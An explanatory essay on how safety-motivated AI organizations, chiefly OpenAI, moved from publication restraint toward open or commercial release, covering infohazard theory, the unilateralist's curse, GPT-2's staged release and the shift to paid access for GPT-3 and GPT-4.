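# How safety-motivated AI organizations' commitments to publication restraint have eroded

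## What publication restraint is, and what counts as its erosion

Publication restraint means withholding research results, model weights, access to a model or a product because releasing them might cause harm. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.) Since 2018, several organizations founded or led by people worried about dangerous AI have said they would practice publication restraint, but many of those commitments have weakened.

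### The custom of open publication

Machine-learning researchers share much of their work freely. They post papers on preprint servers, usually before peer review, and often add the code and model weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with source code. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, early leaders of the field deliberately created this norm of openness so that others could evaluate each advance and the whole field could move forward.

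Researchers also have a private motive to publish. Bostrom points out that they, especially the most talented young ones, want to build a reputation and so prefer employers who let them publish. A laboratory that stops publishing can expect to have more trouble recruiting. Academic conferences still encourage openness. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) describes uploading code and models along with a paper as the standard recommended practice.

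When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit laboratory, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. The original announcement left slight room for restraint with one word, "safely". In the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. On OpenAI's own page the phrase now ends "as possible", so a reader of the current page would miss the qualifier.

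### What a laboratory can hold back

A laboratory can hold back its results and methods, which other researchers could build on. It can hold back a model, either by keeping the weights private or by refusing all access. It can also hold back a product, a finished service the public could use.

These differ in how far a developer can reverse them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a model is both information, in a file people can copy, and a tool people can use. Nobody can recall the file once it is out, and those who have it can pass it on. The tool is easier to control if it stays on the developer's own servers. Under what Shevlane calls "structured access", people use the model through a service without getting the weights, and the developer can watch for abuse, cut off users or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

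Partial restrictions on a released model file tend to fail. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane notes that users could not generate text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes a scale of release options by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted services and downloadable weights to fully open systems. Staged release means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm. OpenAI's 2019 release of its language model GPT-2 is the standard example.

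People who favor withholding models or methods fear two harms. One is misuse, such as using a model to commit fraud, spread disinformation or attack computer systems. The other is that a published method will help every developer, including careless ones, make faster progress towards dangerous systems that nobody yet knows how to control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the second reason in 2018, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*.

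Releasing weights or providing access to a model mainly raises concerns about misuse, while publishing results and methods mainly raises concerns about speeding up progress. A product can raise both, because it gives strangers a capability and shows competitors that it can be built. Structured access is a reasonable response to misuse, but it does much less to address the pace of progress, because a successful paid service can draw money and rivals into the field even if its developer never publishes any code.

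### The case for withholding and the case against

The underlying worry is usually called an "infohazard", short for "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be too, since knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Drawing attention to the most dangerous item among facts that are already public can also be hazardous.

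That last kind complicates restraint, because a laboratory that announces it is withholding something dangerous shows others where to look. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire for this reason. He set out to catalogue the harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of information.

Bostrom does some of that weighing in his later paper on openness. The main argument against open science and open code is that they shrink the leading developer's lead over its competitors, because everyone then has the same algorithms. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six more months of work after the rest of an advanced system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a month behind can do it only by giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful.

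One argument for openness is that outsiders may be better than insiders at spotting safety problems, since people fool themselves more easily about their own system's safety than about its abilities. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Krakovna (2016) found in *Clopen AI* that people who cared about AI safety were divided over openness within a year of OpenAI's founding.

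Bostrom concluded that developers should share safety techniques if doing so reveals little else, and that openness about science and code is less harmful early on than it will be near the arrival of advanced AI. A laboratory might therefore start open and close later. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can reverse its openness, the policy is not a credible commitment to share. For the same reason, the public and rival companies can place little reliance on secrecy that a company can drop whenever it likes.

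Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, took up the narrower question of whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A deep insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it, code helps the less expert, and model weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

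Whether publication helps defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Shevlane and Dafoe disputed the comparison with computer security that critics of GPT-2's staged release had relied on. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. AI misuse more often exploits social habits, which are harder to change. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. They considered only effects on security, though, and left out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of openness, which could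 still justify publishing.

Researchers often say that a result is safe to publish because another group will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to reject that argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice bears directly on whether restraint lasts, but it is demanding, because a laboratory that follows it alone gives up the benefits of publishing and may prevent very little harm.

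*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple model to estimate who would get a withheld capability anyway. Each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at some yearly rate r, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−rt). Commey's starting values for r are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance, so withholding delays the defenders more. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers.

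Low-skilled attackers have almost no prospect of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full capability. This is a good reason to withhold even when withholding cannot keep the capability from states and rich criminals.

In the same model, a head start, where trusted defenders get a system before the public does, can easily fail. If defenders take two years on average to put protections in place and attackers find a substitute in three months on average, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. We can therefore learn little from the length of a delay without knowing what people can do in that time.

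None of this settles the matter in general. Commey ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found each of four release policies best in some of them. Open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of combinations and controlled access in 18.3%, but these shares changed considerably when the ranges of the inputs changed. The inputs are illustrative guesses, and Commey also makes the strong assumption that a laboratory can commit to the policy it announces.

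### When several groups hold the same result

Suppose five groups have each found the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%, even though each group is 90% likely to stay silent. With ten groups, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 65%.

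Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every agent wants the common good, estimates an action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The agent with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for the whole group, even if nobody is selfish or biased. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, four agents are enough to raise that chance to about half.

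If one of the five resolves never to publish, the chance of a leak falls only from 41% to 34%. The remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose mostly involve acting together, by sharing the reasoning, deferring to an institution, or taking a vote and abiding by it. An agent that cannot consult the others can still set itself a higher bar for acting. Bostrom and colleagues cite a success from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions jointly. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

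The 41% figure depends on the groups deciding independently, but AI laboratories watch one another. This could help if they talk each other out of a mistake, but it could also make things worse, because the first release weakens everyone else's reason to hold back.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also raises a historical objection, built on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues. They grant that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have done good on balance, because so much progress came from mavericks. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* corrects the common misreading that the curse afflicts all agents as such, since an agent who knows its own judgment is fallible can act more cautiously. Both points are fair about unilateral action in general, but they help less when a result really is dangerous, because one overconfident group is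 enough to release it.

### Promises, forecasts and descriptions

Much of the later argument about these organizations depends on exactly what they said. A commitment here means a stated promise about future conduct, such as "We will not release the weights before June." The statement "We expect to publish less" is a forecast, and "We generally don't publish this kind of work" describes present practice, so neither is a commitment.

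Someone who makes a promise seems to create an obligation just by speaking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a special puzzle for ethical theories. The hearer gains a claim on what the speaker does next. A forecast gives the hearer only information, so the speaker can't break it, though it may turn out wrong or have been made carelessly or insincerely. A description of practice can be true when it is made and become outdated when the practice changes.

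Real documents mix promises with forecasts. In an early mission text, written when it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised that "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the same sentence, it made a forecast about keeping things private, saying that "in the long term, we expect to create formal processes" for doing so. OpenAI's 2018 Charter likewise has a forecast where many readers remember a pledge. OpenAI wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as quoted by Axios.

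An organization shouldn't be excused just because it wrote "expect" instead of "will". People decide where to work and whom to trust partly on such statements, and an organization that lets people take a forecast as a promise gains their trust without committing to anything. But the charge in that case is that it misled people, which requires different evidence from the charge that it broke its word.

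### Erosion, and how commitments turn out

Erosion is the weakening or end of a restraint before the condition set for ending it is met. If a laboratory promises to test a model for six months before releasing it, and does so, its restraint has not eroded. Restraint can also erode without a promise, as when a laboratory that generally kept its methods private starts to publish them. A commitment can turn out in five ways. The examples here are invented.

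| Outcome | Invented example | Erosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | A laboratory promises never to publish a method for designing toxins, and ten years later it still has not, for the same reason. | No |
| Completed as planned | A laboratory promises to hold back a model's weights until outside testers finish a six-month study, and releases them when the study ends. | No |
| Openly withdrawn | A company promises not to sell any model that passes a certain hacking test, then posts a notice that the promise no longer applies because rivals sell such models. | Yes |
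| Lapsed without announcement | A laboratory promises that a safety committee will read every paper before publication. The committee stops meeting, the papers keep appearing, and nobody mentions it. | Yes |
| Kept for a different reason | A company promises to keep its training methods secret so as not to speed up dangerous work. They are still secret, and managers now explain that the methods are worth money. | Not strictly |

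The last row is an awkward case because the methods stay secret, so by the definition nothing has eroded. But safety no longer motivates the secrecy, which will probably last only as long as it is profitable. Outsiders can find it very hard to distinguish this from a kept commitment, because a company with both motives has every reason to cite safety.

Conditional commitments cause a similar difficulty when the laboratory itself decides whether the condition has been met. A laboratory that promises to wait "until we are confident that release is safe" may be making that judgment a week before a competitor's launch. A condition that specifies a date, a named test or an outside judge leaves much less room for argument about whether it has been met.

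## GPT-2: the staged release of 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI trained it solely to predict the next word of a text, using 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could write a continuation that stayed coherent for a page or more. It made strange mistakes, such as writing about fires under water, and the researchers usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On topics that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its samples were reasonable.

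The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI withheld those weights, along with the training code and dataset, and released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the model. It believed that withholding the model would initially limit how many organizations could do so and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case.

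The February announcement contained just one promise about the release: "We will further publicly discuss this strategy in six months." OpenAI did not say whether it would ever release the full model.

### From withholding to a schedule

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May 2019, in an update to its February announcement. It would now release the models in order of size and share the two largest with selected partners in the meantime. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a change of stance, which seems right. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, treated the small February model as the first stage, though readers of the February announcement could not have known that more stages would follow.

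| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training dataset |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text, the final report |

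OpenAI's earlier posts give the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the models are the same. The last release came 264 days after the announcement.

In its August follow-up, OpenAI wrote that it currently planned to release the full model "in a few months", but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change this. This was the closest it came to setting a condition, and it did not specify how much misuse, or what kind of finding, would stop the release.

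### What the research found

Four outside institutions studied the larger models. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

The best-known result, which OpenAI reported in August, is that 72% of one group of readers judged a GPT-2 article credible, against 83% for a genuine New York Times article. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain described the experiment in an article that Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. They then divided 500 people into four groups, which all read the two genuine paragraphs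 followed by either the rest of the real article or one of the three continuations.

The 72% figure comes from only one group of readers. The least convincing text convinced 58% of its readers, and Solaiman and colleagues reported about 66% for the hand-picked samples overall. With about 125 readers in each group, the 11-point gap between 72% and 83% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the fake might have been almost as credible as the original or much less credible.

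The two paragraphs of real journalism at the top probably also made what followed more credible, and every text continued the same story. People can find an article credible without changing their minds. In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later found that reading such texts did little to change views on policy. The respondents were not typical Americans. According to the paper's appendix, about 57% of the first group surveyed had a college degree, compared with roughly a third of the population. The research was also not fully independent. Kreps and colleagues disclosed that Brundage worked at OpenAI, and that OpenAI gave early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement.

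The 72% figure also came from the 355M model, which anyone could already download. It was only indirect evidence about the two sizes OpenAI was still withholding.

Kreps and McCain compared the model sizes more directly in a second study, for the November report. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, and this time nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the 774M model and the full model was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small increase as a reason to release the full model.

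This is weaker support than it looks. Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become significant with more respondents. They also found that the full model's best results were slightly better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model. A propagandist can throw away bad drafts, so the best stories matter more than the average. If a developer compares each model only with the one it released last, almost every step will look small. OpenAI had already taken the bigger step, from 355M to 774M, before it had these scores.

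The work on detection gave more reason for caution. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful, while existing ones reached the low to mid 90s. Accuracy has to be this high because honest posts usually far outnumber fakes. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 by people, which is about five in six of all flagged posts. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only 990.

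By November, OpenAI's best detector had reached about 95% accuracy on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts, in tests where the researchers knew which model had produced the fakes. A real adversary could change how the model picks its words or train it further on one kind of text. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, a simpler detector's accuracy fell from about 84% to 76%. OpenAI therefore released the full model without the detector it had thought necessary, though it had never made one a condition of release.

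The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2. They trained it further on four collections of writing, one each by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists, and each version then produced text that mostly matched the ideology of its collection. The experiment gave no indication of whether any extremist group wanted to do this.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it, and the people talking showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. Bostrom had warned that drawing attention to a hazard could have this side effect.

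Watching public forums is a reasonable way to find amateurs, but as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, it won't find a government or a criminal gang working in private. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### Replications and imitators

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. Nobody had yet published a full-size model, and one replicator, Connor Leahy, had decided not to publish his after talking to other researchers.

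Before the end of the month, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of OpenGPT-2, a replica of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modeling. They rebuilt the dataset from links that Reddit users had upvoted, and trained the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as the original.

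From then on, anyone could download a model much like the one OpenAI was withholding. The public therefore waited a little over six months for a full-size GPT-2, although OpenAI withheld its own for almost nine.

Other developers copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, and at first held back its larger versions. Hugging Face, a language software company, released a chatbot based on GPT-2 but withheld the large model. The start-up AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size equivalent to models already public.

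This is the best evidence that the episode influenced anyone outside OpenAI. But partial caution had an obvious weakness. The Grover team had held back its largest models, yet two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, modified the code it did share to replicate OpenAI's largest model.

### Why OpenAI finished the schedule

By November, as OpenAI acknowledged, other developers had released larger language models, so delaying GPT-2 further could prevent very little. OpenAI could have published everything in September, but it said it had kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process", which might help developers of more powerful models.

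Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had made a similar argument to MIT Technology Review in August. He said that if researchers succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task as well as a person, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If the field had no such examples, he argued, OpenAI would have to create them. On that view, the staged release was worth completing as practice even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

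The outcome here is *completed as planned*. OpenAI discussed its strategy publicly after six months, as it had promised, and released the models in the order it had announced in May. The restraint ended when the plan said it would, so it did not erode. (This applies to the models. The timeline by Solaiman and colleagues lists the release of only part of the dataset.)

The staged release plan was also easy to complete. OpenAI wrote it three months after announcing GPT-2, set no level of misuse that would stop the release, and judged the evidence itself. OpenAI also lost no sales by waiting, because it was not selling access to GPT-2.

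### The objections and the replies

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, described the reactions of many machine-learning researchers as critical and those of people in AI policy as largely positive.

Many of the critics thought OpenAI was using the supposed danger to advertise its model. Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration while withholding the full model from other scientists. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", although his own institute had also released Grover in stages.

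OpenAI wanted attention, since it had set out to start a discussion. Outsiders can't check its motives, but a publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of research and long legal negotiations with partner institutions. OpenAI could also have been worried about the model and still have enjoyed the publicity.

Critics also complained that withholding the model made OpenAI's results harder to verify and slowed work on defenses. Cohen argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output, so secrecy hindered countermeasures more than it hindered replication. OpenAI's later results partly contradict this. A detector built on RoBERTa, a different model that does not generate text, beat detectors of equal size built on GPT-2. Researchers still needed plenty of GPT-2's output to train such a detector, but in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples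 per model for each of two generation methods.

OpenAI's answer on verification was weaker. It shared the larger models with only a few partner institutions, on strict terms. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. They also accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI limited its own. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model.

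Some defenders and critics disagreed about whether GPT-2 posed a new kind of threat, since people had been faking photographs with Photoshop for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The strongest objection was that the delay was futile. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staged release was much use for work so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI had conceded in February that others could replicate the model. It argued that a delay still helps if fewer people have the model at first.

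That answer is reasonable for people who could run a model but not train one, the group for whom Shevlane and Dafoe thought published weights matter most. A spammer in the spring of 2019 was unlikely to rebuild a dataset and obtain $50,000 of computing. But the answer no longer held after late August, when the Brown students put their weights online. Falling costs would eventually have undermined it anyway. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how anyone could by then train the smallest GPT-2.

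### Whether the worry was misplaced

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that in retrospect the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights was obviously "a misplaced worry". He added that the experience led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, disputed this. As Nolan reported, he replied that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, that many security experts had thanked it for its caution, and that none of this depended on expecting a jump.

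The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February announcement was about fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention AGI. Clark's remarks show that OpenAI was partly rehearsing for AGI, but a developer could do that whether it expected gradual progress or a sudden leap.

The lack of reported misuse before November 2019 is weak evidence about Altman's verdict, because the public did not have a full-size model for most of that time. The years since are better evidence, because anyone has been able to download the full weights. No large-scale misuse of GPT-2 has come to light, so the model was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

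The delay could still have been a good decision. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%. Nine times out of ten, nothing would have gone wrong and the caution would have looked needless afterwards, even if it had been justified. The delay caused a few months of inconvenience, mostly to researchers, whereas nobody could have recalled the weights after release if the fears had proved right. A short delay was a worthwhile precaution in February, though by September it was protecting against very little.

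The fear of machine-written propaganda was also more premature than wrong. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that GPT-3, the next model in the series, could write persuasive propaganda. A study covered by PsyPost found that DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site, used AI to publish more articles on a wider range of subjects without losing credibility. Both cases involved later models, so they support the general concern but not the decision to withhold GPT-2. Clark came to see the problem as one of timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quoted him comparing it to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

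OpenAI's later experience counts somewhat against its original fear of misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported that misuse of its models often took different forms from those it had feared most. By April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But a company can reclassify a risk for many reasons, so the change is only weak evidence of the risk's size.

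Brundage worried most that OpenAI's account of GPT-2 set up a burden of proof under which a company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* makes the related argument that when AI is improving exponentially, a developer that waits until it can observe the harm will respond too late. One false alarm over a weak model does little to justify waiting. Altman wrote that future models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and a developer that published such a model's weights to test whether the worry was misplaced could not take them back.

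## OpenAI's Charter and the move from open publishing to paid access

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, ten months before it announced GPT-2. The Charter is a short statement of how OpenAI meant to pursue AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the time, OpenAI published most of its research. Five years later, it was selling access to models whose design it kept secret. OpenAI had predicted in the Charter that it would publish less, but it later gave a different main reason for doing so.

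### What OpenAI wrote in 2018

In its Charter, OpenAI made a very loose promise to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". It said that it published most of its work at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and to make sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" more important.

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that sharing safety research would matter more, but did not promise to share more of it. Elsewhere in the Charter, though, it committed to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". Other laboratories can't adopt research they never see, so this comes close to a promise to publish it.

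The forecast does not mention commercial reasons for withholding results, so a reader in 2018 would have expected OpenAI to hold back a result because it was dangerous, not because a competitor could use it.

The Charter also contains a much more unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

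Honoring this pledge would probably mean shelving products and handing research to a competitor, a far larger sacrifice than delaying GPT-2. Its example of a triggering condition also makes it more specific than most such promises. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival is to AGI. If two laboratories made this pledge and each considered the other careless, they could keep racing to AGI without breaking it.

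However, OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it expected to need substantial resources. An organization that believes it must stay at the front, and raise a great deal of money to do so, always has a reason to keep competing, even if it fears a race.

### Capped profits and the first product

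In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment. The cap would therefore have taken effect only after Microsoft had received $100 billion, so it did little to reduce the pressure to earn money while OpenAI was deciding what to publish.

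When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment, it wrote that it intended to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology. Building a product was the obvious way to cover them, it wrote, but would mean changing its focus. Eleven months later, in June 2020, it launched what it called its first commercial product.

This was a paid service that gave customers access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had described the model's architecture and the mix of its training data in a long paper, but did not release the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers, received the model's continuation, and paid by the amount of text.

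OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would pay for its research, including its safety work. Few people had the computers to run such a large model themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by restricting or ending a customer's access.

OpenAI's paid access is the kind of structured access that Shevlane later described. It suits a business as well as a safety team, because the controls that limit misuse also let the company charge for use.

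| Feature of the service | How it limits misuse | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | OpenAI can ban an abuser | OpenAI can send a bill |
| Records of requests | Staff can spot patterns of abuse | Staff can measure use and see what customers want |
| Limits on volume | Spammers can't produce text in bulk | OpenAI can charge more for a higher limit |
| Private weights | Nobody can strip out the safeguards | Nobody can run the model without paying |
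| Central updates | One fix reaches every user | OpenAI can improve the product or retire it |

Developers are more likely to keep withholding models when doing so is profitable, but outsiders then can't easily tell whether the motive is safety or profit. One test is whether a developer still withholds a model after the safety reason weakens. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in November 2019, by which time other developers had released larger models. In July 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the weights of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights in response.

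This comparison isn't perfect, since OpenAI had improved GPT-3 by then and the latest versions were better than BLOOM. But the company could have released the original 2020 model, which would have added little to what people could already download. Revenue is the more likely reason it didn't.

In September 2020 OpenAI also gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. Microsoft could build the model into its own products, while everyone else had to use it through OpenAI's service. Concern about misuse could explain the license, since a developer might reasonably trust one large company with a model it would not give to the public. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, which could explain the license equally well.

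OpenAI did use its controls, admitting the first customers from a waiting list and reviewing their applications before they went live. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards had made wider access possible. This roughly followed its stated plan to start narrowly and broaden access over time.

### GPT-4 and the competitive landscape

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3, as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. It published a short outline of the training method but no paper. In February 2023 it began selling subscriptions.

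OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's test results at length but left out its size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI briefly attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was then a more important reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected that to change. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, because it would make no sense to open-source a system as powerful as AGI.

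Sutskever's explanation was about effort and imitators, and any company could give it for protecting an investment. OpenAI could make a separate argument that competition and safety overlap, since secrecy helps preserve the lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer could use to work on safety.

| Model | Weights | What OpenAI disclosed about its design | How the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
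| GPT-2 (2019) | Released in stages | Architecture, size and a description of the data | Free download |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Withheld | Architecture, size and the mix of training data | Paid service |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Withheld | A short outline of the training method | Free website |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Almost nothing | Subscription and paid service |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Released | Architecture and size, but not the training data | Free download |

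OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's safety testing, called a system card, which described the dangerous answers testers had obtained from an early version and how far later training had reduced them. This closely matches the 2018 Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less about how to build models and more about their risks. But the system card is less useful than it sounds, because outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on can't easily check the developer's explanation of its behavior.

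### Iterative deployment

By this time OpenAI had come to argue that releasing each new model to the public is a safety measure rather than mainly a risk. It calls this policy iterative deployment. Altman argues that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and needs time to do so, because society and technology "co-evolve".

Suppose a laboratory improves its models at a steady rate. If it releases one every six months, the public faces six modest changes in three years, and schools, banks and lawmakers can adjust to each before the next arrives. If it releases nothing for three years and then releases its best model, the public faces the whole change at once. Until that release, a few insiders have a powerful technology to themselves, and nobody outside can judge whether they are handling it well.

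Early release also lets a developer learn how people misuse a model, which OpenAI had found hard to predict. Mistakes happen while models are still too weak to do much damage, and structured access lets the developer correct many of them.

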